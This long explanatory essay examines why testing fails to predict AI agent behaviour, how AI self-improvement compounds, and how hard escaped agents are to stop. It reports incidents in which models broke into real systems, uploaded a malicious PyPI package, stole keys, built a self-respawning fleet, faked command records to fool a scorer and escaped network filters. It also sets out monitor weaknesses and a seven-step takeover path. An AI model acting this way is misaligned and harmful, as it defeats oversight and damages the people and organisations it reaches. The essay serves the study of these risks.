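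The squared error of an estimate from n random samples shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the sum of these errors for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on grows without limit. The researchers also made a stronger conjecture, that analysis could always keep this sum finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports methods that do so for several mathematical problems, but also a counterexample, found by an internal OpenAI model, which shows that it isn't always possible. The counterexample doesn't refute the original conjecture. But ARC's plan also needs a description of the inputs the model will face, and that description goes out of date when an agent's own discoveries change its situation.

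### When runs stop being separate

The 0.1% limit holds only while the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent is safe for its first 50 runs, after which the notes it has saved cause it to fail in 5% of runs. Testers who run 3,000 fresh copies once each will see no failures. Their limit is correct for a fresh copy, but the agent that customers use a few months later fails at 50 times that limit. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues simulated changed in a similar way.

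A shared store of notes can make the forecast even less accurate. Suppose each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering a harmful trick. A test of 3,000 separate runs will miss it about 74% of the time (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). If the runs stay separate after release, about 10 in 100,000 will use the trick. Now suppose the first run to discover it saves it in the shared notes, and every later run reads and copies it. Each run's chance of discovering the trick independently is still 1 in 10,000, but the first discovery comes after about 10,000 runs on average, so about 90,000 of the 100,000 runs will use it instead of 10.

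Real agents don't copy everything they read. Most of the Google DeepMind agents that noticed the faulty grader refused to exploit it. But if just 5% of later runs copied the trick, that would still be about 4,500 failures.

Agents' choices can be correlated even when the agents don't share notes, because copies of one model tend to respond alike to the same information. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each agent in a group of nine chose which service to use. Researchers added a number to each agent's prompt. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others the numbers differed, but the full set of prompts was the same in both arrangements. With two of the models, agents chose each service about as often in one arrangement as in the other, yet the groups' results differed markedly. Testing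 the agents individually would have shown almost no difference between the arrangements.

### Safe agents, less safe teams

Teams can also behave worse than the same model does alone. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, at $4,000 each would already bring the average to $1,080. The agents had to choose how to balance lives against money.

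Either a single AI agent wrote a program to detect sepsis, or a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases detected was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only about 5 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

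More capable models didn't always make worse teams. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither a single-agent test nor a test of the same kind of team on a different task predicted how a team would behave.

The sepsis teams failed largely because each agent kept to its own part. Teams were less likely than single agents to try the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix it if they did. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This explanation fitted the news task less well. The study covered only Claude models and relied on one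 of them to label the behaviour.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams of agents in which each agent worked for a different person and all of them shared a scarce resource, such as a computing budget. The researchers chose requests that a single agent could handle, so that any shortfall would come from poor coordination. When one Claude Opus 5 agent acted for everyone, it achieved 64% of the best possible value from the budget. A team whose members could message each other achieved 30%, and a team without messages achieved 7%.

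As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Models also differed in ways that would be hard to see when testing a single agent. GPT and Qwen agents frequently shut down or shrank other agents' jobs without asking, while Opus 5 agents never did. These results concern wasted resources more than danger, but they make a successful trial with four agents weak evidence of how sixteen will behave.

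### A common failure that no test covered

Tests can miss harmful behaviour even when it isn't rare. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden string from a simulated network. The model was told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

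Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It registered an account on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the transcript with clearer evidence that they were real, it behaved much the same way until the evidence was unmistakable.

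Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real or simulated. Its tests had also underestimated the importance of a training choice. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it couldn't succeed. The version trained without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version more useful. Anthropic released it and now considers that decision a mistake.

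The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in July, when Mythos 5 used invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, about 21%, ten runs of the right test would have had about a 90% chance of finding the problem, while another 300,000 runs of the wrong test might not have found it.

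After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated versions of several situations and tested a range of models in them. The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Model | Did something severely harmful in a hacking exercise | Tried to leave its isolated environment | Attacked a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
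| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behave similarly in the hacking exercise but not in the escape test. Sonnet 4.6 does much better than Mythos 5 on one of these tests and worse on the other. Anthropic warns that the rates of bad behaviour are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke it.

The two newest models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Only better training would make the models safer outside a test.

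A model's statement that nobody real is involved may be a weak reason to discount its bad behaviour in a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

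A single instance of good behaviour can also mislead. In one of the four incidents, an internal Anthropic model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that point, it stopped in only about 5% of the reruns.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 argued from tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models that its models' misalignment posed little risk of catastrophe as of July. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reached the same conclusion as their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, mainly because they thought the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on safeguards and alignment training.

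They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic's own study of the incidents had found a weakness in a monitor designed to catch reckless actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of what Mythos 5 did in the PyPI incident, but about 50% when researchers removed the model's written reasoning, which included claims that everything was simulated.

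The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change.

A judgement that risk is low because capability is limited holds only while capability stays limited. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists the possibility that capabilities and behaviour change suddenly as models grow. An agent that builds its own tools may also become more capable between one model and the next, when nobody has scheduled a new review. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

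### Testing again after each change

Developers can copy an agent, along with everything in its memory, and test the copy instead of relying on a test they ran months ago. This gives a new limit for the agent as it is that day. They can also inspect what agents share. The table uses the earlier example of a trick that each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering, on the assumption that every inspection finds the trick in the shared store and removes it.

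| How often someone inspects the store | Average failures in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Never | About 90,000 |
| Every 1,000 runs | About 4,800 |
| Every 100 runs | About 500 |
| The runs share nothing | 10 |

Frequent inspection prevents most of the copying, but the trick still arises independently in about ten runs. That may be acceptable if each failure is a wrong refund, but inspecting the store afterwards is too late if a single failure can do irreversible harm.

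Some evidence suggests that tests can predict ordinary behaviour well. *The perilous state of frontier AI* cites OpenAI's June 2026 work on forecasting a model's behaviour by simulating its release, using about 1.3 million conversations. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough for many decisions. The method could not detect behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company combines fixed tests with monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour.

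Researchers also need to test whole teams to learn which repairs work. Srinivasan and colleagues brought the sepsis teams back to roughly single-agent behaviour by having the manager write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of safety. Having the agents review each other didn't reliably help. In a simulated clinic, Paliskara and colleagues gave teams of Opus 5 agents clearer instructions about urgent patients. The share of cases the teams handled successfully rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent without those instructions.

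If each model or month of learning changes an agent only a little, the last test will usually be a fair guide to the next. The record is mixed. Anthropic scored models on how far they twist evidence to justify what they are doing, from 1 for the best behaviour to 10. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, Mythos 5 about 4 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6, so the middle model was the worst of the three. But Anthropic had already described milder forms of this behaviour in earlier models, and it regards the incidents as more severe cases of known problems. That supports Kapoor and Narayanan's expectation that warnings will come first. Anthropic could tell from the warnings what kind of failure to expect, but not how bad it would be or what would set it off.

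Repeated testing gets harder as an agent builds more outside itself. A copy of the river agent's memory would include its notes about the reservoir, but the testers would also need a reservoir for it to control. The agent might notice that a simulated reservoir wasn't real, and a failed test on the real one could leave the farms without water.

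## How fast does self-improvement compound?

A system that keeps improving will have changed by the time its test results are in. Suppose a safety review takes three months. If the system's capability doubles every year, it will grow by about 19% during the review, and if it doubles every month, it will grow to eight times its starting level.

Slow gains leave people time to find and correct faults, while fast ones may not. Rapid progress also means bigger jumps from one released model to the next, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that society then loses the chance to learn from the harm that intermediate models do. Some defences can't speed up as much as the threats they are meant to stop. For example, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines faster, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine and give it to each patient.

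The vaccine example comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether AI that does AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Its authors include OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. In *The window for action may close*, Stan (2026) says that another author, Dawn Song, is also Meta's vice president of AI research, and that they all wrote in a personal capacity. Bengio, who warns against building autonomous agents, and Clune, who builds them, both signed the paper.

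### A model of compounding

The paper borrows a model from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software, E the research effort that goes into improving it, and t time:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up discovery. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of discovery. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

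Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of hardware. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes 12 months.

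| λ − β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 20.2 years |

AI improves itself in all three rows. In the bottom row, each improvement takes longer than the last, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows too fast for the extra researchers to offset. So even if Socher is right that each gain helps produce the next, progress could still slow down.

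### Current estimates

Chan and colleagues take their figures from a study of three areas of AI research by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The study's central estimates average to a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39 and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

The same formula gives infinite capability after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible and that the model must break down sometime before then. The formula gives the tenfold speed-up only two months before the 19-month mark, so the most dramatic part of the forecast falls in the period where the model is least reliable.

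The estimates are uncertain. Progress speeds up only if λ/β is above 1, and in two of the three areas the 90% range for this ratio extends well below 1. The λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of discovery by about 2.6. Ord explains that in the original version of the model λ is at most 1, because people who work on a subject at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

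One possible explanation is that computing power grew quickly in the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers came from bigger computers. If λ were really 1 and β stayed at 1.01, the growth rate would stay almost constant. But both figures come from the same data, so a lower λ would probably mean a lower β. Most estimates also err in the other direction by leaving out improvements made after a model's main training, including better scaffolds, which produced all of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains.

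### Is the loop strong enough yet?

The model above applies once AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the research. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. In the past, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, so effort has had to double with each doubling of efficiency to keep progress steady. For AI alone to supply that added effort, each 4.5-point gain in capability must double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. Above that threshold, progress would speed up without any more people or computers.

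They put the actual figure at about 9%. Anthropic's engineers, asked how much Claude multiplied their productivity, gave answers averaging about fourfold, and over the period in question Claude's score had risen by 16 points:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. If the true figure were twofold, each point would add only about 4%. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest point has probably added more than the first.

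The threshold is uncertain because it assumes that λ/β, or something close to it, is 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would lower the threshold to somewhere between 13% and 8%. At the bottom of that range, 9% would already be enough. The comparison is rough because the two papers define research effort slightly differently, but it shows that "not yet" depends heavily on a ratio that nobody knows well.

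### What the model leaves out

AI research needs computing for experiments as well as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI has enough computing to run about 20 million AI researchers, assuming that expert-level systems need no more computing than today's. But running that many would leave no computing for their experiments. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. It is unclear whether they do, since researchers can sometimes predict how a large model will behave from very small ones.

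Some steps also take a long time no matter how many researchers there are. Training a leading model can take three months or more, but in the calculation that ends with a tenfold speed-up, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the "generation time", and proves that capability can't shoot up towards infinity unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. Developers can shorten the loop by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how far that can go.

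AI may also speed up one part of the work and leave another as it was. Suppose a system runs two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's use to nothing, the total falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress is fast until the unimproved part slows it down. They also think, much as Pope does, that AI could improve very quickly at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, without improving nearly as fast at anything else.

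### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

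The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That might be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

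METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. That would mean AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast if the overall speed-up is 2 times, and about 1.3 times as fast if it is 1.4 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks that causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

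Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a real concern, especially for anyone who wants the race to slow down, but it means readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Much of the removed evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

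In August, Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the company had passed 2. One indicator in that version implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than the public wording.

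Progress can double in pace without compounding. If AI tools double a laboratory's speed once, its progress will follow a steeper straight line. Progress compounds if each improvement in the tools also makes the next one come sooner, and the line then keeps bending upwards. Telling these apart takes several measurements over time, and METR compares only two periods.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further in the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. But the world's supply of AI computing grows about 3.3-fold a year, which would make a shortage of computing for experiments hard to see. The growth model, by contrast, assumes that companies stop adding computing.

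### What counts of code can show

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and the typical engineer there merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect of an eightfold rise if each line were as good and as concise as before. However he modeled it, a researcher's output would more than double, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

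People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them, which makes controlled trials valuable. When METR (2026) ran one with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a later trial, tasks took about 18% less time with AI for some of the same programmers and about 4% less for new recruits, but both results were also consistent with no effect. METR considers the later trial very weak evidence of the size of the gain because of selection effects in the sample of programmers and tasks.

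Other companies have reported how much they use AI, but these reports are even weaker evidence of how fast they are progressing. According to Chan and colleagues, Google reports using AI in almost all work that involves writing code, though more for some tasks than others. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used to run models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

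Heavier use of AI might not make progress faster. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort each year to keep the same pace, and AI may be supplying the extra effort. Progress would then look steady, though it would have slowed without AI.

### Research without a clear answer

Most of these measurements cover tasks with clear answers, which research often lacks. Even on tasks that a computer can score, models' performance varies widely. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even people given 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's own debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. A rising score on a benchmark index may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model does research as a whole.

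The evidence on models' judgement is mixed. Anthropic compared the research decisions of Claude models with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, studied four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in carrying out ideas and in taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Taste is close to what Byrnes calls discernment, which a system needs most when nothing else can check its work.

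Such weaknesses don't stop AI from speeding up research in which a person chooses the question and a computer scores the answer. They would matter more in the closed loop described by Chan and colleagues, who nevertheless expect models to get better at such work. They tentatively project that, if the recent trend in the length of tasks AI can complete continues, AI will be doing research projects that take people months by mid-2028. That length used to double about every seven months and has doubled about every three since 2024. The change began before AI wrote most of Anthropic's code, so progress can speed up considerably for other reasons.

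### The route these figures leave out

All of this concerns AI that helps to build the next model. Byrnes treats learning from experience as a separate route, which needs no new model. Benchmarks normally start a model afresh on each task, so an index of model capability would barely reflect what an agent had gained from six months of building up notes and tools. METR could find no acceleration at a company whose agents were learning quickly from experience, and it could find a great deal at a company whose agents retained nothing between runs.

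Ord's generation time suggests that this second route could be faster, because long training runs would not slow it. A new model takes months to train, while the Darwin Gödel Machine went through 80 rounds in about two weeks, or roughly one every four hours. On OpenAI's message board, an agent copied the idea of a mailbox within minutes of seeing one.

But a short loop compounds only if it keeps producing gains. The head start that hyperagents got from earlier experience had mostly disappeared after 200 rounds. The estimates of λ and β come from decades of published research by people, and there is little reason to expect the same values for agents that learn from their own notes. To test whether such learning compounds, researchers could freeze a model's weights, let its agents work on one kind of problem for several months, and give new problems each week to two copies, one with the agents'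 accumulated files and one without. The learning would be compounding if the performance gap between the copies grew by more each week than the week before.

The routes may also combine. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system built only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn efficiently and update their own weights while in use. Automated research would then have supplied what Byrnes thought public models lacked in 2025. A company's index could rise steadily until the month it started using the discovery.

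## Can such a system be stopped, and what rules treat it as a separate risk?

Anyone who controls the computers an agent runs on can stop it. In the river example, stopping the agent would not remove its job from the laboratory's queue, delete its notes from the shared folder or revoke its access to the reservoir's scheduling system. The next agent to read the notes could continue the work.

Something similar happened at OpenAI. On 13 July 2026, agents obtained a signing key from Artifactory, the service that had hosted their message board. Artifactory uses this key to create login credentials, so anyone who holds it can make a new administrator login whenever staff cancel the old one. On 19 July, agents on another model regained administrator access this way, using key material that earlier agents had left behind, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

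### What people would have to remove

To stop the agents, Hugging Face closed the flaw that had let them in, removed their footholds from several server clusters, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, Dwarkesh Patel quotes the company's technical report, which describes a "self-respawning fleet across 11 nodes". Deleting the fleet's programs one at a time would not have stopped it, so Hugging Face wiped and rebuilt one of its own core clusters.

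Credentials alone can be a large job. Agents at OpenAI read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the company's own security monitoring tool. If staff had a 99.9% chance of correctly replacing each secret, independently of the others, the chance of replacing them all would be

0.999⁹⁵⁶ ≈ 0.38

One missed secret may be enough to let an agent back in. Secrets are among the easier things to deal with because a company usually has a list of them, while nobody has a list of the notes an agent has left in places it wasn't supposed to use.

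| What may remain | Inside one company | Across the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the agent | The company can search its own machines and switch them off | Many owners have to find and stop copies, and one survivor can start more |
| Stored knowledge | Staff can delete files, but backups may keep them | Anyone may have copied a public post or file |
| Accounts and keys | Staff can cancel them centrally | Each service has to cancel its own |
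| Channels | Staff can close a shared store | Almost any site that accepts text can replace it |
| People and firms that rely on the system | Managers can order staff to stop using it | Customers may resist, or have no substitute |

Some of what agents do cannot be undone, even when everyone cooperates. During the July attack, agents copied private test data into a public Hugging Face dataset, where others could download it. Deleting files also does not change a model's weights, and the agents that rebuilt OpenAI's message board may have been repeating behavior learned in training. OpenAI locked away the main model's weights, which took that model out of use but did not affect other models with similar training.

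Reliance on a system can protect it from being shut down, even if the system does nothing to resist. A hospital that schedules operations with an agent has a good reason to oppose a sudden shutdown, even if it knows the agent is faulty. Gartner, a consultancy, advises firms to make sure they can keep working when an AI supplier has to go offline. Firms that follow this advice make it easier for a government or a developer to order a shutdown.

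How hard a system is to stop also depends on where it runs. Stan reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) that large models run across many data centres built to avoid any single point of failure, and that their developer may not control all of them. Even so, NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* considers data centres easier to disconnect than AI running on people's own devices. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* notes that a model is easy to copy and move, but a deployment that draws hundreds of megawatts is not. A system spread over the internet therefore could not be both small enough to hide and large enough to do a great deal. Splitting it into many small groups that share results on a message board could ease this limit, and more efficient models would ease it further.

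In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR found no decisive barrier to escaped agents multiplying on a large scale, since they could earn money from scams, buy computing power and hide it in many places. In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute used *RepliBench* to test five models on some of the abilities this would require: obtaining resources, copying out model weights, starting copies on new computers and keeping them running. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But the models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up a deployment that would last.

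The 2025 models are now old. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found working credentials and set up programs that restarted themselves, so they did at least some of what was hard for those models. They did it from computers that OpenAI was paying for, which is much easier than earning the money to rent computers.

### Cotra's path to loss of control

Ajeya Cotra of METR worries most about a rogue deployment inside an AI company, meaning agents that run there without the knowledge or permission of those responsible. These agents would be close to every new model the company trained, and could use its computers instead of having to find their own, as agents on the internet would.

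In August 2026, Cotra described how this could lead to a takeover. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her account, and she filled in the steps in her interview with Patel.

| Step | Has anyone seen it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Agents work together towards something their developer doesn't want | Yes, on the message boards at OpenAI |
| 2. They gain control of the company's computers | In part. On 19 July, agents had administrator access to a research cluster before OpenAI stopped them |
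| 3. They start new agents that no person launched, with monitoring switched off | No |
| 4. They weaken the systems that would find them | In part. Some agents faked records of their commands, but to fool a test's scorer |
| 5. They bring newer models into the group | No. An agent on another model used a key it found, but nobody recruited it |
| 6. The company hands its research and operations to agents the group controls | Companies are handing over work, but control by a hidden group is conjecture |
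| 7. Governments and armed forces come to depend on these systems, and the group takes power | No |

The third step would change a great deal. The agents at OpenAI had to work within fixed budgets, and Cotra thinks they probably would have started new agents if they could. The new agents, with no task of their own to finish, could have worked full time on ways to cheat. She doesn't think the agents METR studied had permission to start new agents, but says the ones that gained administrator access on 19 July might have.

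She expected agents to be able to set up a covert, lasting deployment within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She also wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging how far agents' behaviour had come in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not the probability of a takeover.

The agents' indifference to being caught by people makes the path less likely. Those that reached OpenAI's cluster on 19 July were so conspicuous that they set off a security alert, and OpenAI shut them down quickly. Cotra calls the agents' lack of interest in humans perhaps the most important mitigating factor, but thinks it may be fragile. The agents built their plans around an automated scorer because they had read a paper that described one. She thinks they would probably have made equally ambitious plans to fool people if the paper had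 described human reviewers. This is plausible, since the same models can write a tactful personal letter, but nobody has tested it.

It is also unclear what would hold the group together. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test, and later models with other tasks might have no reason to share that goal. Cotra suggests that a group set up to help with impossible tasks might gradually shift to mainly preserving itself, because the versions of the group that did so would last longest. This is possible but entirely conjectural. New models might also refuse to join. Some of OpenAI's agents left the message board, one after reasoning that the attack was "clearly unethical", and most of the Google DeepMind agents that noticed the faulty grader refused to exploit it. A hidden group would need only some models to join, but any that refused could report it.

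The whole path is also less likely than any one of its steps. If the first step had happened and each of the remaining six had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of completing the path would be about 12% (0.7⁶). The true figure could be higher or lower, because the steps affect each other. Agents that had disabled the monitoring would find the later steps easier, but a company that caught agents at step three would probably look much harder for others.

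Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the Hugging Face attack was new. That may be true of the techniques, which is a fair reason to expect better security to help. The argument applies less to the third and fifth steps, which would be new. Patel finds Cotra's story very concerning but thinks recursive self-improvement may not fully take hold until the 2030s. Cotra agrees that more time would give people more chances to notice a hidden group, but doubts it would guarantee that they noticed.

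### What OpenAI changed in 2026

The path depends on weak points inside companies, and OpenAI changed its own rules several times in the months after the attack. It first paused research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each job before restarting it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold.

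Under new requirements in the same statement, jobs that run code written by a model need stronger isolation, and a break-in at one point must not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI must now monitor all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

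On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network filtering and used it to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. Stan reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff shut it down manually roughly two and a half hours after the alert. In response, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models, including training and testing, until 1 October. It also said it would not resume training the model involved.

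By then OpenAI had called for written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the goal as a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls this an aspiration. In October, *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced that OpenAI would train and test its frontier models offline. The company had its strongest models look for ways out of the environment, and they found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

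OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central halt, which stops model output in any research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the halt system itself fails. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job now also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

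These are large improvements. If someone had used the central halt as soon as an employee acknowledged the September alert, the agent would have been online for about 16 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours. Offline training also removes most of the places where an agent could leave something. But the halt only stops a model's output, so a program or login that the model has already created could keep working. The offline rule covers only training and testing, and agents that customers use often need the internet to be useful.

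### Where existing rules draw the line

Company rules mostly treat self-improvement as a matter of how fast AI research goes. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for it. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The framework lists self-replication separately as a subject for further research, without a threshold.

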